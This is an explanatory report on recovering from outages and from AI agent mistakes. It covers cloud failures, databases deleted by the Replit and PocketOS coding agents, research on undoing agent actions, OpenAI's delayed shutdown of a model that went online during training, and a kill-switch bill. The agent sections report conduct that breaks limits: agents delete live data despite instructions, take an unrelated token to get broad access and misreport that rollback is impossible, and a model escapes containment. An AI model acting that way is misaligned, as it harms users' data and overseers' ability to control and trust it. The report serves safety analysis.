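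In the AWS outage, 82 percent of the time between the start and the declared end came after engineers had restored the addresses. In the CrowdStrike outage, reaching 97 percent recovery took more than 100 times as long as correcting the file. These figures exaggerate the typical wait because many customers recovered early.

The stopping time in the formula for lasting loss ends with the last harmful action. This leaves out most of the harm from an outage, because a crashed computer costs its owner money until it works again. Restoring the computer does not make up for a missed flight or a day's lost sales. Parametrix, an insurance company, put the losses from the CrowdStrike outage at $5.4 billion, a figure quoted at the congressional hearing.

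### Releasing in stages

Before the outage, CrowdStrike released new versions of the Falcon program gradually, starting with its own staff and then early adopters. Customers could also choose to stay one or two versions behind. But CrowdStrike treated the frequent small files as configuration rather than code, so they skipped these stages. Meyers told Congress that the company now treats them as code. It releases each file to successively larger groups, pauses between groups to check for problems, and withdraws the file if it finds any.

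If the company had first sent the bad file to 1 percent of the 8.5 million computers and stopped when they crashed, about 85,000 would have needed repair. Such a staged release would have reduced the number of repairs, but not the time each one took.

Some machines have to receive each update first, however. Microsoft suggests that customers of its own security product, Defender, put their less valuable machines in the early groups. Cloudflare, which delivers and protects websites, starts some releases with non-paying customers. This reduces the total damage but shifts the risk to people with less influence over the company. The early group also has to resemble the rest, or a fault that affects only, say, a hospital's older equipment may go unnoticed.

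At the hearing, Representative Eric Swalwell pointed out that another security company, Symantec, had crashed customers' computers with a faulty update in 2007. Symantec then began releasing updates gradually and built a way to return a computer automatically to a working state. Microsoft's *The Windows Resiliency Initiative* (2025) required security companies in its partner programme to use gradual release and monitoring. Joint guidance from the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2024) and American agencies covers configuration changes as well as code.

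Staged release would probably not have prevented the AWS outage, because the defect was already in the system when an unlucky sequence of routine updates triggered it.

### Limits on what one process may change

If AWS's system had refused to publish an empty list of addresses, DynamoDB would probably have remained reachable, at least through older addresses that still worked. After the outage, AWS switched off the DNS automation worldwide until it could add protections against incorrect plans. It also decided to limit how much capacity its automatic checks could remove from a single load balancer, which spreads traffic across machines. But when a data centre really has failed, such a limit may keep broken machines in service for longer.

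An accident at Cloudflare shows the value of slowing a process down. *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026* (Tuber and Trumic, 2026) describes a new clean-up program meant to delete blocks of internet addresses that customers had asked to remove. Because its request was missing a value, the program received a list of all 4,306 blocks and began deleting them. It worked gradually, so an engineer could stop it after 50 minutes, when it had withdrawn about 1,100 blocks. According to the company's timeline, restoring the last of them took over four more hours, because some customers had lost only the announcement of their addresses while others had also lost the settings attached to them.

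Cloudflare planned to add a circuit breaker that stops changes when they happen too fast or affect too many customers. The faulty program was part of a safety project meant to replace a risky manual task.

### Practising recovery

After restoring DynamoDB, AWS's engineers took nearly two hours to find a way to clear the lease backlog. The company is now building tests of that recovery process. Engineers can use such tests to learn in advance how much work a restarting system can handle, but the tests require equipment and realistic loads.

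Recovery tools may also depend on the system that has failed. During two Cloudflare outages in late 2025, security controls blocked staff from tools they needed. During one of them, some customers could not log in to change their settings because the login page relied on a Cloudflare service that was down. The company has since created backup access to 18 important services, and more than 200 staff practised using it in April 2026. The wider improvement programme took more than two quarters of intensive engineering work. Emergency access also creates a security risk, since attackers might use it too.

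As another safeguard, software can automatically return to the last configuration that worked, as many Cloudflare systems now do. Recovery then doesn't have to wait for a technician, but engineers have to test that the older version still suits current conditions, because Knight Capital's rollback made its losses worse.

### The delay to urgent security fixes

The main objection to staged release is that attackers can strike before every computer has the update. Meyers acknowledged that customers who delay CrowdStrike's files go without the latest information about threats, and a serious flaw may leave every unprotected computer open to attack.

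Whether the delay is worthwhile depends on how fast the attack is spreading and how often fixes go wrong. Suppose a company has an urgent fix for a million computers, and attackers are breaking into 100 of them an hour. A two-hour staged release allows about 200 more break-ins. If one fix in 1,000 crashes every computer that receives it, releasing to everyone at once causes an average of 1,000 crashes per fix. Testing on 1 percent first reduces that average to 10. Staging therefore prevents an average of 990 crashes but allows about 200 break-ins, so it is worthwhile unless a break-in is at least about five times as harmful as a crash.

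A break-in may well be much more harmful than a crash, since stolen data cannot be recovered. But a fault that crashes computers usually appears quickly, so the company could shorten the delay to 20 minutes. About 33 break-ins would happen in that time, and staging the fix would be worthwhile unless each was 30 times as harmful as a crash. A 20-minute test would miss a fault that takes days to appear. For a very fast attack, it may still be right to send the fix to everyone immediately.

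CrowdStrike's file was not obviously such a case, because neither of the company's descriptions of it suggests that an hour's delay would have been dangerous. *Technical Details* (2024) described the file as aimed at methods newly seen in attacks, while *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), published four days later, described it as gathering data on possible new methods.

On December 5, 2025, Cloudflare faced an urgent threat from a critical flaw in React, software that many websites use. Cloudflare (2025) reports that the company was gradually releasing a protective change when staff noticed that an internal testing tool could not handle it. They turned the tool off through a system that reaches every server within seconds. This triggered an old bug, and sites accounting for 28 percent of the company's web traffic returned errors for about 25 minutes.

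The urgent fix had gone through the slow route. The change that caused the outage could have waited, because it was to a tool with no effect on customers' traffic. Two weeks later Cloudflare concluded that near-instant changes to its whole network were "rarely necessary". Automated alerts had come within three minutes of the change, so even a five-minute trial on a small part of the network would probably have caught the error.

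## AI agents that deleted live data, and research on undoing what agents do

The AWS and CrowdStrike outages cut people off from their data but left most of it intact, whereas an AI agent can delete data. An agent is a program in which a language model carries out a task by calling tools, such as a command line, a database or an email account, and choosing each step based on the last result. Coding agents often have access to the systems a business runs on. One deleted a customer's live database in July 2025, and another did the same in April 2026. Nobody stopped either agent in time, but both customers got their data back.

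### Replit, July 2025

Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for software companies, was building an app with Replit, a service whose agent writes and runs code from plain-language requests. After nine days, the agent deleted a live database of 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies, according to SaaStr's account.

Nobody had knowingly given the agent permission to do this. Replit apps used one database for both testing and live data, so an agent working on the code could change the live records. Lemkin had assumed the two were separate. He had also declared a code freeze, a period when no changes are allowed, and repeated the instruction eleven times in capital letters. But the freeze existed only as text in his chat with the agent, and Replit had no setting to enforce it.

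Lemkin had no time to intervene. He learned of the deletion when the agent reported that the database appeared empty. In a later message, quoted in 80 Level's *AI Coding Tool Deletes Months of Work for Developer*, the agent wrote that it had run a database command without his permission.

The agent then wrongly reported that it had destroyed every earlier version and that rollback was impossible. Two months earlier, Replit had introduced a history feature that saves an app's code and database together. *Replit App History* (Soto, 2025) explains that the database keeps old versions of changed data, so the service can restore an earlier state without copying everything. Lemkin soon posted that the rollback had worked, as LatestLY shows, though Fortune (2025) describes the recovery as manual. The history typically covered only seven days, so if Lemkin had believed the agent for longer than that,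 rollback might have become impossible.

Replit responded by separating the development and live databases. According to its current documentation, the agent's sessions connect to the development database while the published app uses the other, so work on the code does not directly change live data (Replit). Replit also added a mode in which the agent can only plan. SaaStr welcomed this but noted that it still did not enforce a freeze.

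### PocketOS, April 2026

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use to manage bookings and payments. On Friday, April 24, 2026, a coding agent deleted its live database in nine seconds. The agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and the database was on the servers of a cloud company called Railway. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, told the story the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. Railway gave its side in a post by Abdelwahab, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The two accounts agree on most of the sequence:

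1. The agent was working in a test environment when it ran into a problem with a login credential.
2. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume.
3. To do so, it looked for an access token, a stored key that authorises requests, and found one in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to manage web addresses, but it gave access to everything in his Railway account.
4. The agent sent Railway one deletion request, and Railway's system carried it out without asking for confirmation.
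5. The volume held the live database. Its backups disappeared from Railway's control panel along with it.

Crane complained that Railway's tokens could not be restricted. Abdelwahab replied that more restricted tokens existed, but conceded that the process for creating a token had not made the choice clear.

Crane alerted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes, but the deletion had finished long before. The stopping time in the formula for lasting loss was already close to zero, so an earlier alarm would have saved almost nothing, and the outcome depended on how much Railway could recover.

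If someone had deleted the same volume through Railway's website, the company would have waited 48 hours before erasing it, and the customer could have cancelled the deletion. Deletion requests sent by software took effect at once, because customers' automated scripts had always worked that way.

On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect cars, but the rental firms had no record of their bookings. Crane restored a three-month-old backup and helped the firms rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover the rest. Railway had separate off-site backups for disasters, and its staff restored the data from them in about an hour, according to SecureWorld's *When the Machine Guesses*. Crane announced the recovery on April 27, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that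 deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026). Restoring the data therefore took up only a small part of the three-day wait. By then the rental firms had presumably entered new bookings in the three-month-old copy, and someone would have had to merge these with the recovered data.

Railway has since applied the 48-hour delay to deletion requests from software and to the backups. Abdelwahab advises making destructive actions slow and recoverable ones fast.

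Crane emphasized the agent's "confession", a message listing the safety rules it had broken. The message is weak evidence of why the agent acted, because models generate such explanations on request, and Replit's agent had been just as fluent when it was wrong about the backups. The token's permissions are a better explanation. The message is consistent with Crane's account that Cursor's instructions and his own both forbade destructive actions. He also cites a case from December 2025 in which a user typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING" and a Cursor agent acknowledged the order, then ran more commands. Written instructions may make destructive actions rarer, but they do not remove the agent's ability to take them.

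### Why approving every step wears out

To keep a human in the loop, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, originally asked for permission before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the resulting approval fatigue, in which people click "approve" so often that they stop paying close attention, and some turn the requests off altogether.

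Users approve 97 percent of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, published in August 2026. That figure alone does not prove that users are careless, because most commands are probably harmless and a careful reviewer would approve them too.

The software vendor Hyrax reports a more telling test by Anthropic, similar to planting known errors in a benefit reviewer's files. Testers stopped only 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6 percent), and their rate fell from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. An automated classifier stopped 937 of the same commands (89 percent), and its rate did not fall as sessions went on. Anthropic has an interest in this result because the classifier is part of its product, and testers may be less careful than people whose own data is at risk, but the gap is very large.

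People also choose to be asked for approval less often as they gain experience. In an Anthropic study from February 2026, new users let Claude Code run without asking in about 20 percent of sessions, The Decoder reported. People who had used it for about 750 sessions did so in over 40 percent, according to Blockchain News. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for beginners. They had shifted from approving actions in advance to monitoring the agent and stepping in when needed. This may well be a better use of their attention when a mistake develops over several minutes, but it would not have helped PocketOS.

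Hyrax also reports that users reject 39 percent of the plans Claude Code proposes, and infers that they read plans much more carefully than they read individual commands. Users probably reject some of those plans because of taste rather than safety. Still, a person is more likely to give a useful answer to one question about a whole task than to the sixtieth question about a command.

The classifier also missed 116 dangerous commands. If every one had been reversible, that might have been tolerable.

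### The agent's memory and the outside world

Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, divide what an agent has done into two parts. One is the agent's own state, meaning the record of the conversation, notes and results it is working from. Software can always cut this record back to an earlier point. The other is the state of the world, which includes files, bookings, payments and what other people have read.

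Engineers have become good at preserving and restoring an agent's session. Jia, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Four conditions for composing plugin-based agents without a host*, deliberately crashed agents during 197 tasks. A conventional design that kept everything in one program lost all 197 sessions, while their system, Logos, recovered every one. But recovering a session does not retrieve an email the agent has already sent.

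Zhai and colleagues sort actions by their effect on the world:

- **No effect.** The agent reads a file or fetches a web page, so there is nothing to undo.
- **Reversible.** An exact inverse exists. If *a* creates a file and *a*⁻¹ deletes it, doing *a* and then *a*⁻¹ leaves the world as it was.
- **Compensable.** No exact inverse exists, but another action leads to an acceptable result, such as cancelling a ticket for a fee.
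- **Irreversible.** Compensation is impossible or too expensive, as when an agent deletes the only copy of some data.

A more intelligent agent therefore cannot reduce the minimum cost of undoing an action it has already taken. A firm can reduce that cost in advance by giving the agent different tools, such as a booking service with free cancellation, or by leaving irreversible steps until last.

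Zhai and colleagues also propose a rule for users who change their instructions midway. The software finds the earliest compensable or irreversible action that conflicts with the new instructions and goes back to just before it, which removes the conflict while discarding as little good work as possible. They tested the rule in 1,008 runs on simulated tasks of 12 to 15 steps, such as arranging travel. The results were about as good as starting again, and the agent discarded 14.6 times fewer completed steps. Because the tools were simulated and came with correct labels, the experiment tested the choice of where to go back to, not whether a real hotel would give a refund.

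### Five classes and a rule for each

Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, published in November, attach a default permission to each of five classes:

| Class | What recovery requires | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing | Act |
| R1, restorable | A full record of the earlier state, authority to restore it, and no outsider who has seen or acted on the change | Act, then notify |
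| R2, compensable | A known further action with a limited cost | Ask, or stay within an agreed budget |
| R3, hard to recover | Another person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Ask every time |
| R4, irreversible | Recovery is impossible, as with disclosure or permanent destruction | Never act on its own |

The class depends on who is acting and by what route. Had the data been deleted through Railway's website, Crane could have undone the deletion himself, which is close to R1. Because the agent used a different route, only Railway's staff could recover the data, which makes the deletion R3. For three days, Crane had reason to fear that it was R4.

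### Undoing a hotel booking, a payment and an email

Suppose a manager asks an agent to arrange a client's visit on June 3, and the agent plans it for June 13. At 10:00 it saves a copy of a shared planning file and changes the date. It then books a $200 hotel room, pays a caterer's $900 invoice and emails the client the details. At 10:30 a colleague adds the client's nut allergy to the file. The manager notices the wrong date at 11:00, and the agent starts with its last action and works backwards:

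| Action | How to undo it | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Sent the email | Send a correction | The client has read the wrong date and may have booked a flight |
| Paid the invoice | Ask the caterer for a refund | Up to $900, if the caterer refuses |
| Booked the hotel | Cancel | A $30 fee |
| Edited the file | Change the date back and keep the allergy note | Nothing |

The usual rule is to undo actions in reverse order, because later actions tend to depend on earlier ones. The email mentions the hotel, so the client should hear about the mistake before the booking is cancelled. But urgency can matter more. If the bank will release the payment at 11:05, the agent should stop the payment first.

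Only the file edit is reversible. For the other three, the agent has to compensate with a new action, and someone else may have to cooperate. The two classifications disagree about the email. Zhai and colleagues consider an email compensable because the sender can correct it, while Waghmare and Sufi put intended messages to outsiders in R4 because nobody can make the recipient forget them. Each view suits some emails, since a correction deals fairly well with a wrong date but does nothing about a leaked salary list.

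Restoring the 10:00 copy of the file would correct the date but also erase the allergy note. A safer method, the three-way merge, compares the saved copy, the agent's version and the current file, and removes only what the agent changed. If the colleague had added a time to the same line as the date, the software might not be able to separate the two edits, in which case it should ask a person.

The rule for changed instructions would handle this case badly. The software would go back to just before the hotel booking, which is the earliest conflicting compensable action. The wrong date would stay in the file unless the agent corrected it while replanning. The rule is based on the assumption that reversible actions before that booking cause no conflict.

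Discarding the agent's memory also risks making it repeat actions. If the software resets the agent to 10:00, the agent has no record of paying the caterer and may pay again. The reset therefore must not erase the list of actions in the outside world. Waghmare and Sufi mention ACRFence, a system that keeps such a list to restrict what an agent may repeat.

### Tests of the undo button

Waghmare and Sufi tested the shared-file problem on four versions of a small text file. When someone edited a different paragraph after the agent, restoring the whole saved copy erased that person's work every time. A three-way merge removed the agent's edit and kept the later one every time. When both edits were on the same line, the merge stopped and left the file unchanged.

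Databases and code had similar problems. In one test, the agent created a table, someone added a row to it, and the undo command deleted the table. This returned the database to its starting state but lost the person's row. In Git, a program that records successive versions of code, a command to go back one version removed a colleague's later contribution and left the agent's in place. Closing a browser tab was reversible only in some cases. In the tested versions, reopening the tab recovered unsaved text from a plain text box in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari, and none of the three recovered text from an editor with formatting.

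They also drew up a register of 536 tools that agents can use. They labelled 333 as having no effect and 115 as irreversible, which is more than half of the 203 tools that change anything. These labels are drafts. Sufi reviewed 148 of them and agreed with only 75, mostly choosing a more severe class when they differed. For 139 of the ratings, Sufi approved an AI's suggestions in batches, which does little to prevent approval fatigue. The classifying software passed all 738 checks, but the expected answers came from the same rules that the software applies, so the checks do not test whether those rules are right.

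Finally, they applied their permission rules to 2,158 recorded runs by an older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Some runs contained hidden instructions meant to hijack the agent. Their system would have asked for approval before all 29 successful attacks that they could trace to a particular action, while a simple rule based on whether an action reads or writes would have caught 18. Their system would have caught the other 11 because it treats visiting a web page as a possible data leak, since an agent can put private information into the address it requests.

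The system did not reduce the number of requests. In the 1,209 ordinary runs, it would have made 1,904 requests, nine more than the simple rule and equal to about 22 percent of the agent's 8,761 actions. At this rate, a session of 250 actions would produce about 54 requests, by which point Anthropic's testers were stopping only about 5 percent of dangerous commands.

The recovery tests used small artificial files and never had two people writing at the same moment. Nobody has yet measured whether the classes reduce harm in a working business. So far, the tests have been most useful for exposing failures that a firm could look for in its own systems.

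### Treating an agent's work as a transaction

Few researchers have built rollback into agents. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 435 works on agents that keep information between sessions. Only 27 offered any form of rollback, compared with 269 that dealt with retrieving information. None reported how often recovery succeeded after the stored information had become corrupted, or what resources it required. The survey is not exhaustive, but it included a specific search for work on rollback, so it probably did not miss a large body of it. The 27 include systems that only reset the agent's memory, so systems that undo a payment or another outside effect are even rarer.

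Some of this work borrows from databases, where a transaction is a group of changes that either all take effect or all fail. A long task run as a single transaction can block other work until it finishes, so in 1987 the computer scientists Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed the saga. It divides the task into steps, each with a compensating action prepared in advance to undo or offset its effects. If step four fails, the system runs the compensating actions for steps three, two and one, in that order.

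*POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) describes two agent systems of this kind. In SagaLLM, a language model writes the compensating actions when it plans the task. STRATUS keeps a list of completed actions, and a separate undo agent reverses them if a measure of severity gets worse. The paper's own system, also called POLAR, checks whether actions can be undone before the agent takes them. People write down in advance how each tool's effects can be undone and give each method a score from 0 to 1. POLAR gives a sequence of actions the score of its lowest-scoring step and blocks the sequence if that score is below 0.8. If cancelling a hotel scored 0.85 and recovering a payment scored 0, POLAR would allow the booking on its own but block a sequence that included both the booking and the payment.

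The researchers tested POLAR and a simplified saga system with six models on simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telephone company. POLAR raised the average score in 8 of the 18 combinations of model and business, and the saga system did so in 7. On the airline tasks, weaker models often improved, while stronger ones usually did worse. The best model's airline score fell from 0.66 to 0.54 with POLAR and to 0.57 with the saga system. These scores measure completed tasks, not prevented harm, so a lower score may be acceptable in exchange for safety. But businesses will be tempted to turn the protection off if it makes their best agent complete fewer tasks.

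### Which actions to leave to agents

Agents can reasonably read, search and write drafts without asking, and can edit files if the system keeps every version and merges later changes. But once an agent has read private data, it should not be able to send anything to an address that nobody has approved.

A budget suits compensable actions, but as at Citigroup, the limit has to apply to the total. If cancelling a hotel room costs $30, each mistaken booking looks cheap, but 20 of them cost $600. A $150 cap on possible cancellation fees would stop the agent after five bookings.

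For deletion, a delay is better than a request for approval because it still works if nobody is paying attention when the agent acts, provided it lasts long enough for someone to notice. The PocketOS agent acted on a Friday afternoon, so a 48-hour delay would have ended on Sunday. Crane noticed at once, but an office that closed for the weekend would not have found out until Monday. It would need a delay of at least three days or an alert that reached someone at home. The agent must also be unable to shorten the delay. A person can individually authorise deletions that cannot wait, such as removing a password published by mistake.

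A short delay also helps with routine emails and payments, since the sender can cancel them before they go out. Only a few actions then need approval: disclosing confidential information, paying someone new, changing who has access to a system, or destroying the last copy of something. Crane wants the confirmation to go through a channel the agent cannot use by itself, such as text messages, but this works only if the agent cannot read them.

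None of these permissions is safe if the undo fails. Before giving an agent access to live data, a firm should delete a test database through the same route the agent would use, let someone add new records, and try to recover both the database and the new records. Such a test would have shown PocketOS that deleting its data also deleted the backups.

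## OpenAI's delayed shutdown of September 2026 and proposals for government-ordered shutdown

On September 20, 2026, an OpenAI model gained limited internet access while in training. An automated monitor raised the alarm within minutes and somebody saw it, but the run went on for about two and a half hours. OpenAI had more than two hours to stop its model, while Lemkin and Crane had no chance to stop the agents that deleted their data. American politicians were already proposing that AI companies maintain kill switches, and some wanted officials to be able to order companies to use them.

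### From the alert to the stop

According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), monitoring raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The run should then have shut down automatically but did not. Someone stopped it by hand another two and a half hours later, for a total stopping time of up to 168 minutes. *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026) gives two and a half hours for the whole episode, so the true figure may be slightly lower.

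Under the rule OpenAI announced in August, staff had 30 minutes to clear an alert of the most serious kind before they had to pause the activity. These alerts concern a likely breach of a critical security boundary, and a model reaching the internet from a closed environment seems to qualify. The table compares what happened with what the rule would have required, and with an immediate decision to stop followed by a halt within 35 seconds, the standard OpenAI later adopted.

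| Minutes after the start | What happened | August rule | Immediate decision, 35-second halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| Acknowledgement | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| Latest time to decide | No limit took effect | 45 | 18 |
| Run stops | 168 | Soon after 45 | Before 19 |

The run therefore lasted about two hours longer than the August rule allowed. Almost 90 percent of the time taken to stop it came after a person had acknowledged the alert. A person had to end the run because the automatic stop failed, but that does not explain why it took so long. Staff may have assumed that the automatic stop had worked, or they may have been investigating. TechSpot does not report which. The manual stop worked once someone used it, so most of the delay was probably in deciding to stop the run.

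The August rule has a sensible default, because staff who cannot tell whether an alarm is real have to stop the run. Knight's technicians did the opposite when they searched for the fault while the router kept sending orders. But the rule can fail like any other supervision, because people must remember to apply it. A timer would be safer, because it would halt the run after 30 minutes unless a named person cancelled it. OpenAI would have to test the timer regularly, since its automatic stop failed when the company needed it.

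This delay seems to have done little harm. According to TechSpot, the model contacted an outside chatbot while trying to answer a research question. If it had sent anything confidential, ending the run would not have undone the disclosure, because a message cannot be recalled once an outside service has received it. A model that spent the same two and a half hours attacking other companies, as OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face in July, could have done far more harm.

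### The pause until October 1

OpenAI then extended the suspension beyond the one run to training and evaluation of its most capable models, and to any use of them with tools. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, reported that the company would not resume until it had confirmed that the gap in its controls was closed and had tried further attacks on the system itself. Training resumed on October 1 after 11 days, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026).

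OpenAI planned to abandon that run and start a new one with further improvements to the model's alignment. Repairing the environment alone might not have been enough. If a forbidden shortcut helps a model earn a reward during training, the model may still tend to take it after engineers have closed it off. Starting again is an expensive form of rollback, but it removes whatever the model learned during the run.

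This was the company's second pause in less than three months. Kahn took the new escape as a sign that the security improvements announced after the first were insufficient, which is hard to dispute. Condon (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that OpenAI expected to have to "hit pause" again.

During the pause, OpenAI also proposed in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. Ideally this would be a safety case, an organised argument from evidence that a system is safe enough to operate, as used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI calls this an aspiration because models can develop abilities that nobody predicted. Preparing the documentation would at least make staff decide what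 evidence would justify restarting before they are under pressure to get an idle system running again.

### A halt within 35 seconds

OpenAI's *Control Room* describes the company's new central system for tracking and stopping models in its research infrastructure. The system covers models' work in training, evaluation and data processing, and halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene.

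Those 35 seconds would have been about 0.3 percent of the time the shutdown took in September. If staff had taken just as long to decide, even the fastest switch would have saved little time. The standard is still useful because a person may be more willing to order a stop if they know it is quick and affects only one job. It also removes doubt about whether the equipment caused a slow response.

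How Control Room behaves when it breaks may matter more than its speed. OpenAI designed it to keep working when other systems fail. If Control Room itself goes down, the models' output should stop, whereas in September the model kept running after the automatic stop failed. However, a fault in this one central system could interrupt all of the company's research. If that happens often, managers will be tempted to weaken the connection between Control Room and the models.

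Thirty-five seconds is much shorter than hours, but Knight's router could have made more than 50,000 trades in that time, and the PocketOS agent deleted a database in nine seconds. A halt order therefore cannot replace limits on what a model can access. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, accordingly lists containment, alignment testing and monitoring as separate layers of protection.

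### Where an AI system can be stopped

In September OpenAI owned the model, ran the training and controlled the off switch. Other incidents may involve several companies. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez, Ji et al., 2026), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), explains that people can intervene at many levels, from the software that connects a model to its tools down to the chips and the power supply. The owner of each level is technically able to act, and may not be the company that developed the model.

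Their examples, together with the actions that current proposals mention, suggest roughly the following levels:

| What is stopped | Who usually controls it | What else stops |
|---|---|---|
| One account | The company offering the model | That customer's legitimate work |
| The software that lets a model use tools (its "harness") | The maker of that software | Other customers' agents that use it |
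| One or more network addresses | A network operator or hosting company | Anyone else using those addresses |
| The whole model | The developer, or a cloud company that runs it | Every service built on the model |
| One chip | The data centre's operator | Any other job on that chip |
| A data centre | The operator or its power supplier | The work of unrelated customers |

The higher rows suit cases where the offender is known. If a criminal is using a commercial model through an ordinary account, the provider can close the account and hardly anyone else will notice. An agent that has escaped without its developer's knowledge is harder to stop. It may be running on machines rented from one company, calling a model hosted by another and attacking a third. Stopping it may require identifying several owners and getting them to act together.

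Feldgoise and colleagues suggest asking where the incident comes from, what the least disruptive way to end it is, who can do that, and how anyone will know it worked. These are good questions, but answering them takes time. PocketOS knew within ten minutes what had happened and whom to call, but by then its data was gone. A company can prepare most of the answers by keeping a list of its suppliers, their emergency contacts and what each supplier can switch off.

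Trying the least disruptive action first can also prolong the harm. Suppose staff need ten minutes to apply and check each measure. If closing an account, blocking a tool and blocking a group of network addresses all fail, they stop the whole model only after half an hour. This gradual approach is a reasonable way to spare other customers if the harm is recoverable. If the agent is publishing medical records, it would be better to stop the model at once and restore access for innocent customers one group at a time.

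### What the AI Kill Switch Act would require

The most detailed proposal is the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a US House bill by Ted Lieu, a California Democrat. Its text is dated July 13, a week before OpenAI discovered that its agents were attacking Hugging Face. The bill would give the main role to the Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the director of CISA, the department's cybersecurity agency.

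A company would be covered if it operates a "covered technology" or a system that contains one, offers that technology to others through a hosted or similar service, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. A covered technology is an AI system whose development used computing power that would cost more than $100 million at market prices. Personal, academic and non-commercial use is exempt.

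These limits spare small firms, but revenue is a poor measure of danger. A start-up could spend $2 billion training an extremely capable model and fall outside the law because it had hardly any customers yet. The bill partly addresses this by requiring the Secretary to update both definitions within 90 days and then every year, considering national security and what the systems can do.

The Secretary would issue a rule requiring each company to be able to stop running a model, cut off all its users, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down. The bill does not expressly require companies to test these abilities, though OpenAI's automatic stop did not work in September.

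The Secretary would have to consider requiring a range of responses, matched to how serious and immediate the risk is. A company might slow a model down, reduce its computing power, disable one of its capabilities, suspend it or shut it down. It might also move services that depend on the model to a backup or an earlier version.

Returning to an earlier version is the most useful of these for customers, because their services keep running. It works only if the company has kept the old version ready and knows it suits current conditions. Knight's rollback spread the fault because the old code misread new orders. A business that has rebuilt its software around a newer model may have similar trouble. The earlier version may also have the same flaw.

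**What counts as an incident.** Any of four things would qualify, provided it happened outside structured testing:

- The system interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- It does something its developer or operator did not intend, and this kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage.
- It hides a capability, an intention or an action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
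- It causes a "loss-of-control scenario", in which it pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. Examples include changing its own safety restrictions and gaining unauthorised access to its own weights, the numbers that make up the model.

A company would have 15 days to report an incident after learning of it.

The Secretary could order the company to take proportionate action after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence and determining that an incident had occurred. The company would have to preserve the model's weights and operating records, warn users where practicable and confirm that it had carried out the order. Preserving the weights would make a mistaken shutdown partly recoverable, since the company could start the same model again.

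CISA would verify the company's compliance with the shutdown order through audits, operating data, on-site inspections or other forensic work. The Secretary of Homeland Security would have to send Congress a report on the incident and the order.

The company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but would have to obey the order in the meantime. The Secretary would have five days to reply, and silence would count as a refusal. The company could also challenge the order in the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days.

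A company could be fined up to $20 million a day for disobeying an emergency order or breaking the rules that surround it, and up to $2 million a day for other violations. A company that earns $10 billion a year from a model takes in about $27 million a day, so the fine alone might not persuade it to obey. But the Attorney General could also ask a court to order the company to comply.

An exception for technical defects could weaken the whole scheme. A violation caused by a defect would not count if the company corrected the defect within 30 days of discovering it. This encourages companies to look for faults and repair them, but it could also excuse a company whose shutdown control failed during an emergency.

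### The bill applied to September 20

The bill may not have covered the model that OpenAI was training. OpenAI earns far more than $500 million a year and offers its models to the public, so it would be a covered company for its released products. But the conditions refer to making "such technology" available and earning money from it. If "such technology" means each model separately, the law would not cover an unreleased model, which has no customers or revenue. If it means the company's large AI systems in general, the duties could extend to internal models too. A sentence about training and internal use would settle the question and would be worth adding, because a model can act on the internet before anyone sells access to it.

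The bill's definition of an incident causes more trouble because it excludes structured testing, and Kahn reports that the agent was being tested on a search task. The exclusion is reasonable, since testers deliberately provoke bad behaviour and companies would test less if every bad result could bring a shutdown order. But the behaviour in September extended beyond the test. If the exclusion ended when a system reached the outside world, it would still protect testing but would not cover escapes.

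Even without that exclusion, the case would have to fit one of the other categories, because nobody died and there is no sign of $100 million in damage. According to TechSpot, the model was trying to answer a research question, so it seems to have pursued a goal it was given by means it was not allowed to use. Lawyers could argue at length about whether that is a goal "not intended" by the developer. A simpler test would be whether the system exceeded the access its operator authorised.

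If the bill applied, OpenAI would have had until October 5, four days after training resumed, to report the incident. OpenAI published its account on September 25. A government that learned of the escape that day could have inspected the repairs or ordered the pause to continue, but it could not have shortened the run.

### How fast an order could arrive

OpenAI could instead have telephoned CISA as soon as staff acknowledged the alert, 18 minutes after the start. If the three offices had needed an hour to consult and half an hour to prepare and deliver an order, the order would have arrived 108 minutes after the start. That would have been an hour before OpenAI stopped the run, but an hour later than its own August rule required. The consultation could easily take longer at three in the morning or with one official travelling.

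The bill also sets no deadline in minutes for obeying. It requires the company to preserve its records, notify users and confirm its compliance "as soon as practicable". A government could add a time limit for the halt itself, such as OpenAI's 35 seconds, but this would do little to shorten the determination.

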